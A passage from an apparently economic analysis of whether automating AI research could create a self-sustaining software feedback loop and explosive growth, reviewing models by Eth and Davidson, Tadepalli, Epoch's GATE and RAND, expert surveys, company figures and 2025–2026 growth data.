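Ord derives the condition for acceleration in a few steps. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or how much research each chip can do, and C for the number of chips. If AI systems do all the research, research effort is C × A, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

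Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up as software improves if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. Bloom and colleagues estimated returns of only 0.32 for the whole US economy, so the software loop can sustain itself only if AI software is much easier to improve than technology in general.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

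| Papers needed for each doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Researchers | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as for the last | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Twice as many | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three rows, but in the last row the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the equations give infinite efficiency after eight months.

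The next table shows how much the exact value of the returns matters. It assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a month, a starting pace Eth and Davidson consider plausible once AI does all the research.

| Returns to software research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
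| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

Whether returns are just above or just below 1 makes little difference over the first few doublings. Even with returns of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. The initial jump in the number of researchers would cause much of that progress, and returns would mainly determine how long the fast pace lasts.

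Returns must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what any program can do on a given chip. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit is close to human ability. They also expect developers to train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which would leave much room for more efficient learning. Trammell proposes a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, which could slow the loop before software reaches its limit.

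### Estimates from past software progress

On a steady path, returns to research equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This makes it possible to estimate them from the work of human researchers, before AI does the research.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind from Epoch AI for several fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's later estimate for language models.

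| Field | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 | Not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Not given |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. Researchers usually measure research effort by counting people, which ignores changes in those people's ability and in the computers they use. The estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models also describe the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run.

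Eth and Davidson made two upward adjustments of up to a factor of two each, one for improvements that developers add after the main training run and one for abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gave a range of roughly 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips every year. Each new generation of hardware let those researchers try algorithms that nobody could have tested before, and some of these were probably easy discoveries. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have fewer such opportunities.

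That adjustment turns a range that favours acceleration into one centred near the threshold. Chan and colleagues calculate that with returns of 1.2 to 1.9 and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half after full automation.

### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to copies of a weak AI model, because adding more copies doesn't help if none of them can design a useful experiment.

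His model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform, written α. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, and people do the tasks AI can't. As in the previous section, σ is below 1, so the scarcest tasks limit how much the others contribute.

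Let L be the number of human researchers and X the number of human researchers that the chips can match on automated tasks. Total research effort can't exceed either of these limits:

L + X

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

One limit, L + X, is the total labour available. The other comes from the tasks that only people can do, and its formula is the one for the gains from partial automation in the previous section, with 1−α in place of f. The table uses Tadepalli's equation with σ = 0.5. Research effort equals 1 when people work without AI.

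| Work the chips can do, compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 times | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 4.0 | 55 | 100 |
| 999 times | 4.0 | 93 | 925 |

Research effort soon stops rising if AI gets cheaper but learns no new tasks. It also stops rising if AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper, because the chips have to divide the same amount of work among more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in the semi-endogenous model, because without these gains a fixed number of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth, however many tasks each can do.

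Acceleration therefore requires two kinds of returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The smaller of the two eventually determines whether progress speeds up.

### What recent data imply

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three studies of training efficiency, and the combined estimate is 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency growth factor by the logarithm of the staff growth factor gives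 efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software rather than more computing power. To work out how much research each doubling automates, he also needs to know how much of the work consists of tasks of each length. Using 96 tasks that METR timed people doing, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. With σ = 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45.

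To account for uncertainty, he drew each input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are too poor for a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

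Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. One of the four estimates counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, and finds a total gain of only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. Using that estimate alone would put efficiency returns at about 0.1. Roodman and Emberson's figures implied that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 8.5-fold a year, excluding the effect of hardware, which would put returns at about 2.5. But part of that fall comes from using more computing power in training to make models cheaper to run. With a fixed stock of chips, developers could do this only by taking chips away from other uses.

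The capability estimate of 3.45 may also be less secure than it appears. The 60% figure comes from only 15 of METR's timed tasks, those that took people longer than four hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, capability returns fall to about 1.4. If σ is instead set to zero, meaning that research needs every task in fixed proportions, they fall to about 1.3. Both changes together lower them to 0.5. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most research and are scored automatically.

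The model only partly resolves the objection about students and Radford. Within each task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts as a cheaper AI doing the same task. He considers this more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole. The model therefore leaves out explosions driven by superhuman judgement, which are central to some other forecasts. It also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks, though that share can shrink towards zero.

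### Experiments need chips too

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers, but real researchers also need chips for experiments. If the number of chips were fixed, a growing AI workforce would have fewer chips per researcher. Whether this stops the loop depends on whether researchers can make up for having less computing power by thinking more.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to measure how easily one can replace the other. Their results depend on what counts as computing power for research. Tadepalli reports that when they counted all research computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so a company could replace much of one with the other. When they instead counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the elasticity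 was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power, and AI researchers can't keep increasing their own number on fixed hardware.

The difference arises because the largest models keep growing. Suppose better software makes training ten times as efficient. A company could then run ten times as many experiments of the same kind. But if it uses the gain to train more capable models on the same number of chips, and only experiments at that new scale are informative, it can't run any more useful experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

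Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could often learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also work on the software around a model, which takes little computing power to test. These methods make it less likely that a shortage of chips would stop research entirely, but research would still be slower than with unlimited chips.

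Long training runs could also slow the loop, since the largest can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest dividing efficiency gains between better models and shorter runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Each further cut would leave less of the gain for improving models, so progress would accelerate less than the simple equation implies.

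### Software alone, or the whole economy

The software loop differs from the feedback between output and digital workers described in the section on copying. The software loop could run inside one company, with fixed hardware and no effect on the company's sales. That feedback is much slower because AI has to produce things people will pay for, and factories have to turn the proceeds into more chips.

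Either loop could work without the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration in which AI quickly gets better at improving algorithms but hardly better at most paid work. Economic output might then change very little. Returns to software research could also be below 1 while digital workers still earned enough to pay for many more. Evidence against a software explosion is therefore not necessarily evidence against explosive economic growth.

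Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for producing more chips. By these estimates, the slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration.

The loops can also reinforce each other. In NBER Working Paper 35155, Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which several kinds of research improve one another and higher output pays for more research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the model uses a table showing how much 1% more of each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of these links, is above 1.

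A simplified version shows what goes into such a condition. Suppose the amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending on chips. Spending on chips is a fixed fraction of output, and λ is 1. AI does a share f_S of software research, f_H of chip research, f_A of all other research and f_Y of the work of producing goods. Growth then accelerates if

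f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(0.7 × β_A) + f_Y > 1

- **f_S/β_S** is the software loop. Based on the estimates above, β_S is about 1.
- **f_H/β_H** is the loop through better chips. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for transistor density gives a β_H of 0.2, so returns are 5.
- **f_A/(0.7 × β_A)** is the loop through technology in general, where β_A is 3.1. Dividing by 0.7 includes the extra machines that a more productive economy can afford.
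- **f_Y** is the direct loop, in which AI labour produces output that pays for more chips.

The terms add up, so none of the loops has to exceed 1 by itself.

| Where AI does part of the work | Sum of the terms for a share f | Share needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f × 1 | 100% |
| Chip research only | f × 5 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | f × 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | f × 7.46 | 13% |

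These thresholds are surprisingly low, mostly because chips have improved so much for each additional researcher. Eth and Davidson cite returns of about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warn that this may be an overestimate. If returns fell to 2 as chips approached physical limits, the last three thresholds would rise to 50%, 33% and 22%. Crossing a threshold is also weak evidence of how fast the loop would run, because the hardware part is still delayed by the time it takes to build new factories.

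The formula also assumes that σ is 1, so AI's contribution stays the same however cheap its labour becomes. If σ is below 1, automating a fixed 13% of tasks could not sustain acceleration. Automation would have to keep spreading to more tasks. Davidson and colleagues' result on bottlenecks also depends on automation advancing fast enough.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues let AI do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The equations reach infinity within six years. In the simplified formula, growth accelerates when the total contribution from automation exceeds 1. Fully automating software research contributes 1, so even a little automation in other sectors is enough to make growth accelerate. Automating 5% of the work in those sectors adds 0.32, mostly through better chips.

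### How much AI contributes to AI research now

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. collected most of the following figures from company reports and surveys.

| Measure | Reported change or level |
|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Research and development work that AI completed at Anthropic with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
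| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs coding AI | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| Self-reported productivity gain in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold |

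None of these directly measures how much faster AI itself is improving. More lines of code may not mean more useful code, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Coding is also only part of research. If it takes a third of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole project 1.4 times as fast.

AI systems still fail at some important research tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 couldn't solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But in some situations AI systems are better than people at predicting which research ideas will work.

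Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work that people did themselves or supervised closely fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a decline of about 25%. His estimate from METR's tasks implies a decline of about 65% over that time. If Anthropic's slower rate continued for a year and software caused the same 46% of the decline, capability returns would be just under 1 instead of 3.45. The comparison is imperfect because companies don't immediately use AI for everything it can do, and five months is a short period. Still, it suggests that capability, like efficiency, could hold back the loop.

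Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole software loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume returns to research are 1, so those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

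One estimate, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, puts the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be. Even if it stayed at that strength, the same growth in staff and chips would eventually produce software progress about 2.4 times as fast as without the loop.

The 9% figure is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. AI companies could greatly improve the estimate by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and computing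 power, perhaps using AI researchers to keep the cost down, and compare the teams' progress.

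## Which differences the explosive-growth forecasts depend on

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In other forecasts, the whole economy grows by 30% a year. Acemoglu considers only the tasks that firms can realistically automate in the near term. The highest forecasts assume that AI can eventually do every task and that people can use output to build more AI workers.

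### Davidson's report and a sceptical review

Davidson wrote his 2021 report partly to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She estimated that the chance of AI making world output grow by 20–30% a year was about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. He asked whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss estimates this high.

Most of the long-range growth forecasts Davidson found take technology and the number of workers as given, often basing the number of workers on UN population projections. AI can't speed up growth in these models, because higher output affects neither technology nor the number of workers. When he changed standard models so that capital could replace labour, they typically predicted explosive growth.

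Output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year over the past 150 years, which suggests that growth will continue at a similar rate. But over a longer period, growth has accelerated. World output growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold increase would have precedent. Davidson gives the steady trend more weight for the near future, because its data are better, and the accelerating trend more weight over longer periods. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu later put the chance at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

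Benjamin Jones, the economist who studied the burden of knowledge, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He objected that the tenfold increase depends on the early growth rate chosen. If growth was once 0.03%, it has since risen 100-fold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth seem possible. In his view, the only solid fact is that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same objection to dismiss 3% growth.

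Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, while the average American today has only about 100 times the income needed to survive. He described this as repeating all of history's gains ten times over. Growth rates measure proportional change, and by that measure the increase is about one and a half times all past growth (a factor of 10^3 compared with 10^2). That is still an extraordinary change for 25 years. New equipment would have to replace airports and power plants soon after they were built, and their owners and workers would resist.

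### GATE: how much automation is enough

Epoch AI's GATE model adds the production of AI to a standard growth model. As the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains, it has three linked parts:

- Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. Both kinds of research get harder as efficiency rises.
- Computing power used for training determines which tasks AI can do. Once automation begins, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks until AI can do all of them. Computing power used to run the models determines the number of digital workers.
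- People, digital workers, machines and a fixed resource such as land produce output, and some of that output pays for more AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people get the most value from consumption over time. It costs extra to expand the stock of chips or machines quickly.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the default run can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. With the default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, the earlier formula for partial automation gives at most a 2.5-fold rise in output when AI takes over 30% of tasks. Output that rises 2.5-fold in five years grows about 20% a year, so the result depends on automation happening fast.

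Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers underestimated the benefits of research tenfold, investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers displaced by AI did not move to other tasks. With all three, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks and still became explosive around full automation. Making tasks harder to substitute for each other usually didn't prevent explosive growth either.

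I find these tests less reassuring than they sound, because they all keep the assumption that enough computing power will automate every task. Even when GATE's investors are uncertain about this, full automation always happens eventually. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, also acknowledges that AI in the model can replace people everywhere without needing robots. On the other hand, the model leaves out progress in other technologies, and including it would raise growth.

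The default run also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of its output. Adding the first two obstacles lowers this only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest that real investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know something the model leaves out, but they can't say which explanation matters most.

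### RAND: tools or agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human researchers. In Agent World, it can also do research and ordinary work by itself, so the labour that produces goods is

human workers + ω × χ × computing capital

where χ is the number of AI agents that each unit of computing capital can run, and ω is how many human workers each agent can replace. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

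| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The report's main result is that growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World. Compared with no AI, the gain is 4.0 points. A few extreme runs raise the average. Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.6 times Tool World's on average, but only about 1.7 times when calculated from the median growth rates.

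Growth in Sytsma's model is much lower than in GATE, largely because there are fewer AI agents, even though they can do all work from the start. Sytsma lets the economy spend between 0.3% and 10% of output on computing, while GATE's default starts at 24%. So even an economy that can buy AI workers may grow at an ordinary rate for decades if it buys few of them or each needs a lot of hardware.

χ explained more of the difference between the two worlds than any other input. The share of output invested in computing and the agents' productivity as researchers also mattered a lot, while their productivity in ordinary work, ω, mattered much less. But χ and ω multiply each other in the equation, so doubling either has the same effect on production. χ ranks higher partly because Sytsma varied it 1,000-fold and ω only tenfold.

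Agent World grew fastest in runs where AI systems made up at least 90% of researchers. By 2045, its annual growth rate in these runs exceeded Tool World's by at least 15, 25 or 30 percentage points (different parts of the report give different figures). These runs probably also had the most AI workers making goods, so they don't show how much of the growth came from research. In 2% of runs, where agents were few and inefficient, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World.

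### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and the public about US growth from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey included a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can work in any home or factory.

| Group | Expected growth, 2045–2049 | Expected growth if AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress |
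|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The experts' disagreement about long-run growth was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. They noted that businesses took decades to benefit fully from electricity and computers, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that the population is ageing. Several also noted that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to mention scientific breakthroughs.

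The rapid scenario specifies what AI can do, but not how many AI systems there are or how much output goes into building more. AI counted as having an ability if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. For AI that can do all human work, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives growth from below 2% to above 30%, depending on what each digital worker costs. Two respondents who agree about the scenario and growth theory could therefore still give very different answers.

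An older survey that Davidson cites found even less support for explosive growth. Every expert was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey included no information about AI or the long history of accelerating growth, and the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. Surveys like these are good evidence of what economists believe, but nobody has a track record of predicting growth in an economy with human-level AI.

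### Removing one difference at a time

The next table starts with an economy where AI can do every task and output can be used to buy more AI. Each row removes one difference between AI and additional people. "Only delays" means the economy still reaches the same growth rates, but later. T marks a result from a published test, and E marks one that follows from the equations in earlier sections.

| Property removed | Stops growth from accelerating? | Slows growth? | Only delays it? |
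|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment in copies | Yes: λ/β + d falls from 1.32 to 0.62 (E) | Yes: 2.0% a year instead of 5.8% (T, Sytsma) | No (E) |
| No training delay | No (E) | Yes: to about 60% of the original rate with a delay of a few years (T, Erdil and Besiroglu); from 32% to 7% with 20 years (E) | No (E) |
| Shared training cost | No: λ/β + d falls from about 2.0 to 1.32 (E) | Yes: from 30% to about 6% if each copy needs its own $150,000 of schooling (E) | No (E) |
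| Speed | No (E) | For a time (E) | Yes (E) |
| Breadth of substitution | Yes: growth eventually falls towards 0.5% if people keep 3% of tasks (T, Jones and Tonetti) | Hardly at all for about 75 years in the slower of two simulations (T, Jones and Tonetti) | No (T, Jones and Tonetti) |
| Software loop | No if AI can do all work; yes if it does only 5% of the work outside software research (E) | Yes (E) | Yes if AI can do all work (E) |

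Acceleration depends most on reinvestment and breadth. Shared training and the absence of a childhood mainly affect the growth rate, but by enough to determine whether growth is explosive. An economy that grows by 7% a year and accelerates slowly could take many decades to reach 30%.

The software loop is the main exception to the first row, because it could increase the number of AI researchers without more hardware. By Tadepalli's estimates, this is possible but far from certain. When AI can do all work, growth can accelerate without a software explosion. GATE, for example, produces explosive growth, even though Potlogea and Ho say the model cannot produce a software explosion as people usually imagine it.

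The published tests are less precise than they may appear in the table. Tool World removes both AI's ability to work alone and the economy's ability to buy more workers, so Sytsma's comparison tests both at once. Jones and Tonetti's model has machines in general and no separate stock of digital workers. None of the tests uses a model with all six properties.

### Many slow workers or a few fast ones

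Considering two opposite kinds of AI helps check the table. The first is cheap to copy but thinks no faster than people. If each system costs $15,000 and people save 20% of output, the economy initially grows by 30% a year, as before. The systems' lack of extra speed matters only in research, where more copies have to make up for it.

With λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers at a tenth of the speed make progress about a third as fast. A tenfold larger workforce would make up the difference. At 30% growth, the economy gets there in less than nine years, so slow thinking delays acceleration by at most that long. (This assumes that land and other fixed inputs don't become scarce in the meantime, and that nothing limits how many researchers can usefully work in parallel.)

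Now suppose that AI systems think 50 times as fast as people, but nobody can make more of them. They replace a country's researchers one for one, and people still do all other work. If experiments speed up too, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology that had been improving by 1% a year starts improving by 50% a year. That is more than enough for explosive growth, but growth stays explosive for less than a year. After ten years technology is improving by 3.6% a year, and growth keeps falling towards its old rate. Output per person ends up about six times as high as it would have been otherwise.

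If experiments take up half of each project and don't get faster, the gains are much smaller. Technology improves by just under 2% a year at first, and output per person eventually rises by 36%. A fixed number of AI systems could produce lasting acceleration only if they kept finding ways to make themselves faster, which again depends on the software loop.

The table implies that the economy with slow copies soon overtakes the one with a few fast thinkers, provided the copies can do every job.

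### Why electricity and computers didn't speed up growth

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year while electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers have spread. Charles Jones, whose article Conversable Economist summarises, points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone who knew this in 1970 might well have predicted much faster growth. Without all these inventions, growth might even have fallen below 2%.

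Growth models would not have predicted acceleration from these inventions, because none of them allowed the economy to turn output into workers who could do every job. Steady growth is therefore good evidence that a technology can be extremely useful without changing long-run growth, but weaker evidence about a technology that removes the limit on labour.

It is harder to tell whether AI will remove that limit. Benjamin Jones cites a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such productivity made food cheap, and farming fell from about half of US output to a couple of percent. He expects the same to happen to work that AI automates. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, for example, but more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

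Some of these bottlenecks would remain even if AI could do every human task. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle, and testing a physicist's theory may require a larger particle collider, even if the physicist is an AI. AI could help design both, but someone still has to build them. I think the history of steady growth should lower our estimate of how soon AI will do every task more than our estimate of how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

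### Models far outside their data

All the models here use parameter values from economies that grew by a few percent a year. The estimates of returns to research are based on human researchers, and the exponents on labour and capital come from a world where machines could not do most jobs. Nobody knows whether these values would stay the same at 30% growth. Some of the models also predict infinite output.

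A model that predicts something impossible must fail at some point, but that could happen at 10% growth or only after output has risen a thousandfold. Forecasts of 2% growth have a similar problem, since human-level AI would end the conditions that produced that trend.

Potlogea and Ho note that critics attack GATE from both sides. Some say it ignores robots, slow adoption and the market power of AI companies, while others say it ignores a software explosion and progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho think there is too much uncertainty for anyone to be more than 99% sure that explosive growth will happen this century, or that it won't. That seems right to me, although it allows almost any forecast in between.

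### Regulation

Governments could limit AI even if it could produce explosive growth. They could tax chips, restrict the largest training runs or require people to do certain jobs. Reserving jobs for people reduces breadth, which the table suggests can eventually stop acceleration. A chip tax makes digital workers more expensive, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, doubling the cost of a digital worker lowers growth from 30% to about 18%.

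Formal rules may not have much effect. In his reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggested that AI might do most of a professional's work while a licensed person signed off on it. He also expected places with looser rules to prosper and others to copy them. If countries with a tenth of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, the faster-growing countries would produce half of world output in a little over nine years. Other countries would be under very strong pressure to change their laws long before then.

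The example assumes that the faster countries can get all the chips they need. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a small group of governments could slow the growth of the AI workforce worldwide if they agreed to. This would have been much harder with tractors or computers. Jones adds that bad government is already a major obstacle to growth, since most people live in countries that use existing technology far less productively than the richest ones. Regulation could plausibly delay explosive growth by years or decades, but preventing it permanently would require governments to keep turning down very large gains.

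### Growth in 2025 and 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This is above the 3.1% average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), but quarterly growth varies a lot. It was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Early estimates also change, and the first one for the third quarter of 2026, published a month before the second, was 3.4%.

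Output per hour of work has risen more steadily. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in businesses outside farming, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the year to that quarter, it rose 2.1% in businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

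World growth has not sped up. The International Monetary Fund puts it at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, so the slower growth in 2026 doesn't show that AI has had no effect. The IMF thinks AI investment offset much of the war's economic damage (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

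These figures rule out explosive growth so far, and they make GATE's default forecast of 23% for 2027 look far too high. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do more. Suppose AI had already raised trend growth by half a percentage point. If growth in a typical quarter is randomly two points above or below trend, the average of four quarters will typically be off by about one point, so the increase would be too small to detect.

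Much of AI's current contribution to output also comes from building data centres, which counts whether or not the AI proves useful. Econbrowser notes that the net effect on US output is smaller than the amount spent, because much of the equipment is imported. It also attributes most of the improvement from the second to the third quarter in the first estimate to goods that companies had made but not yet sold.

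China Securities Journal's *IMF slightly raises its global growth forecast* (2026, in Chinese) reports the IMF's finding that AI makes people much more productive at particular tasks but has had little visible effect on whole economies. In the IMF's scenario of high returns to AI investment, world output in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, about as much as the world economy normally grows in ten weeks.

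Output statistics may be one of the last places a feedback loop shows up. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can look ordinary for decades before it accelerates. The share of spending on new chips that comes from AI systems' earnings, rather than from investors' expectations, would be more informative, because only earnings show that digital workers can already pay for additional digital workers.
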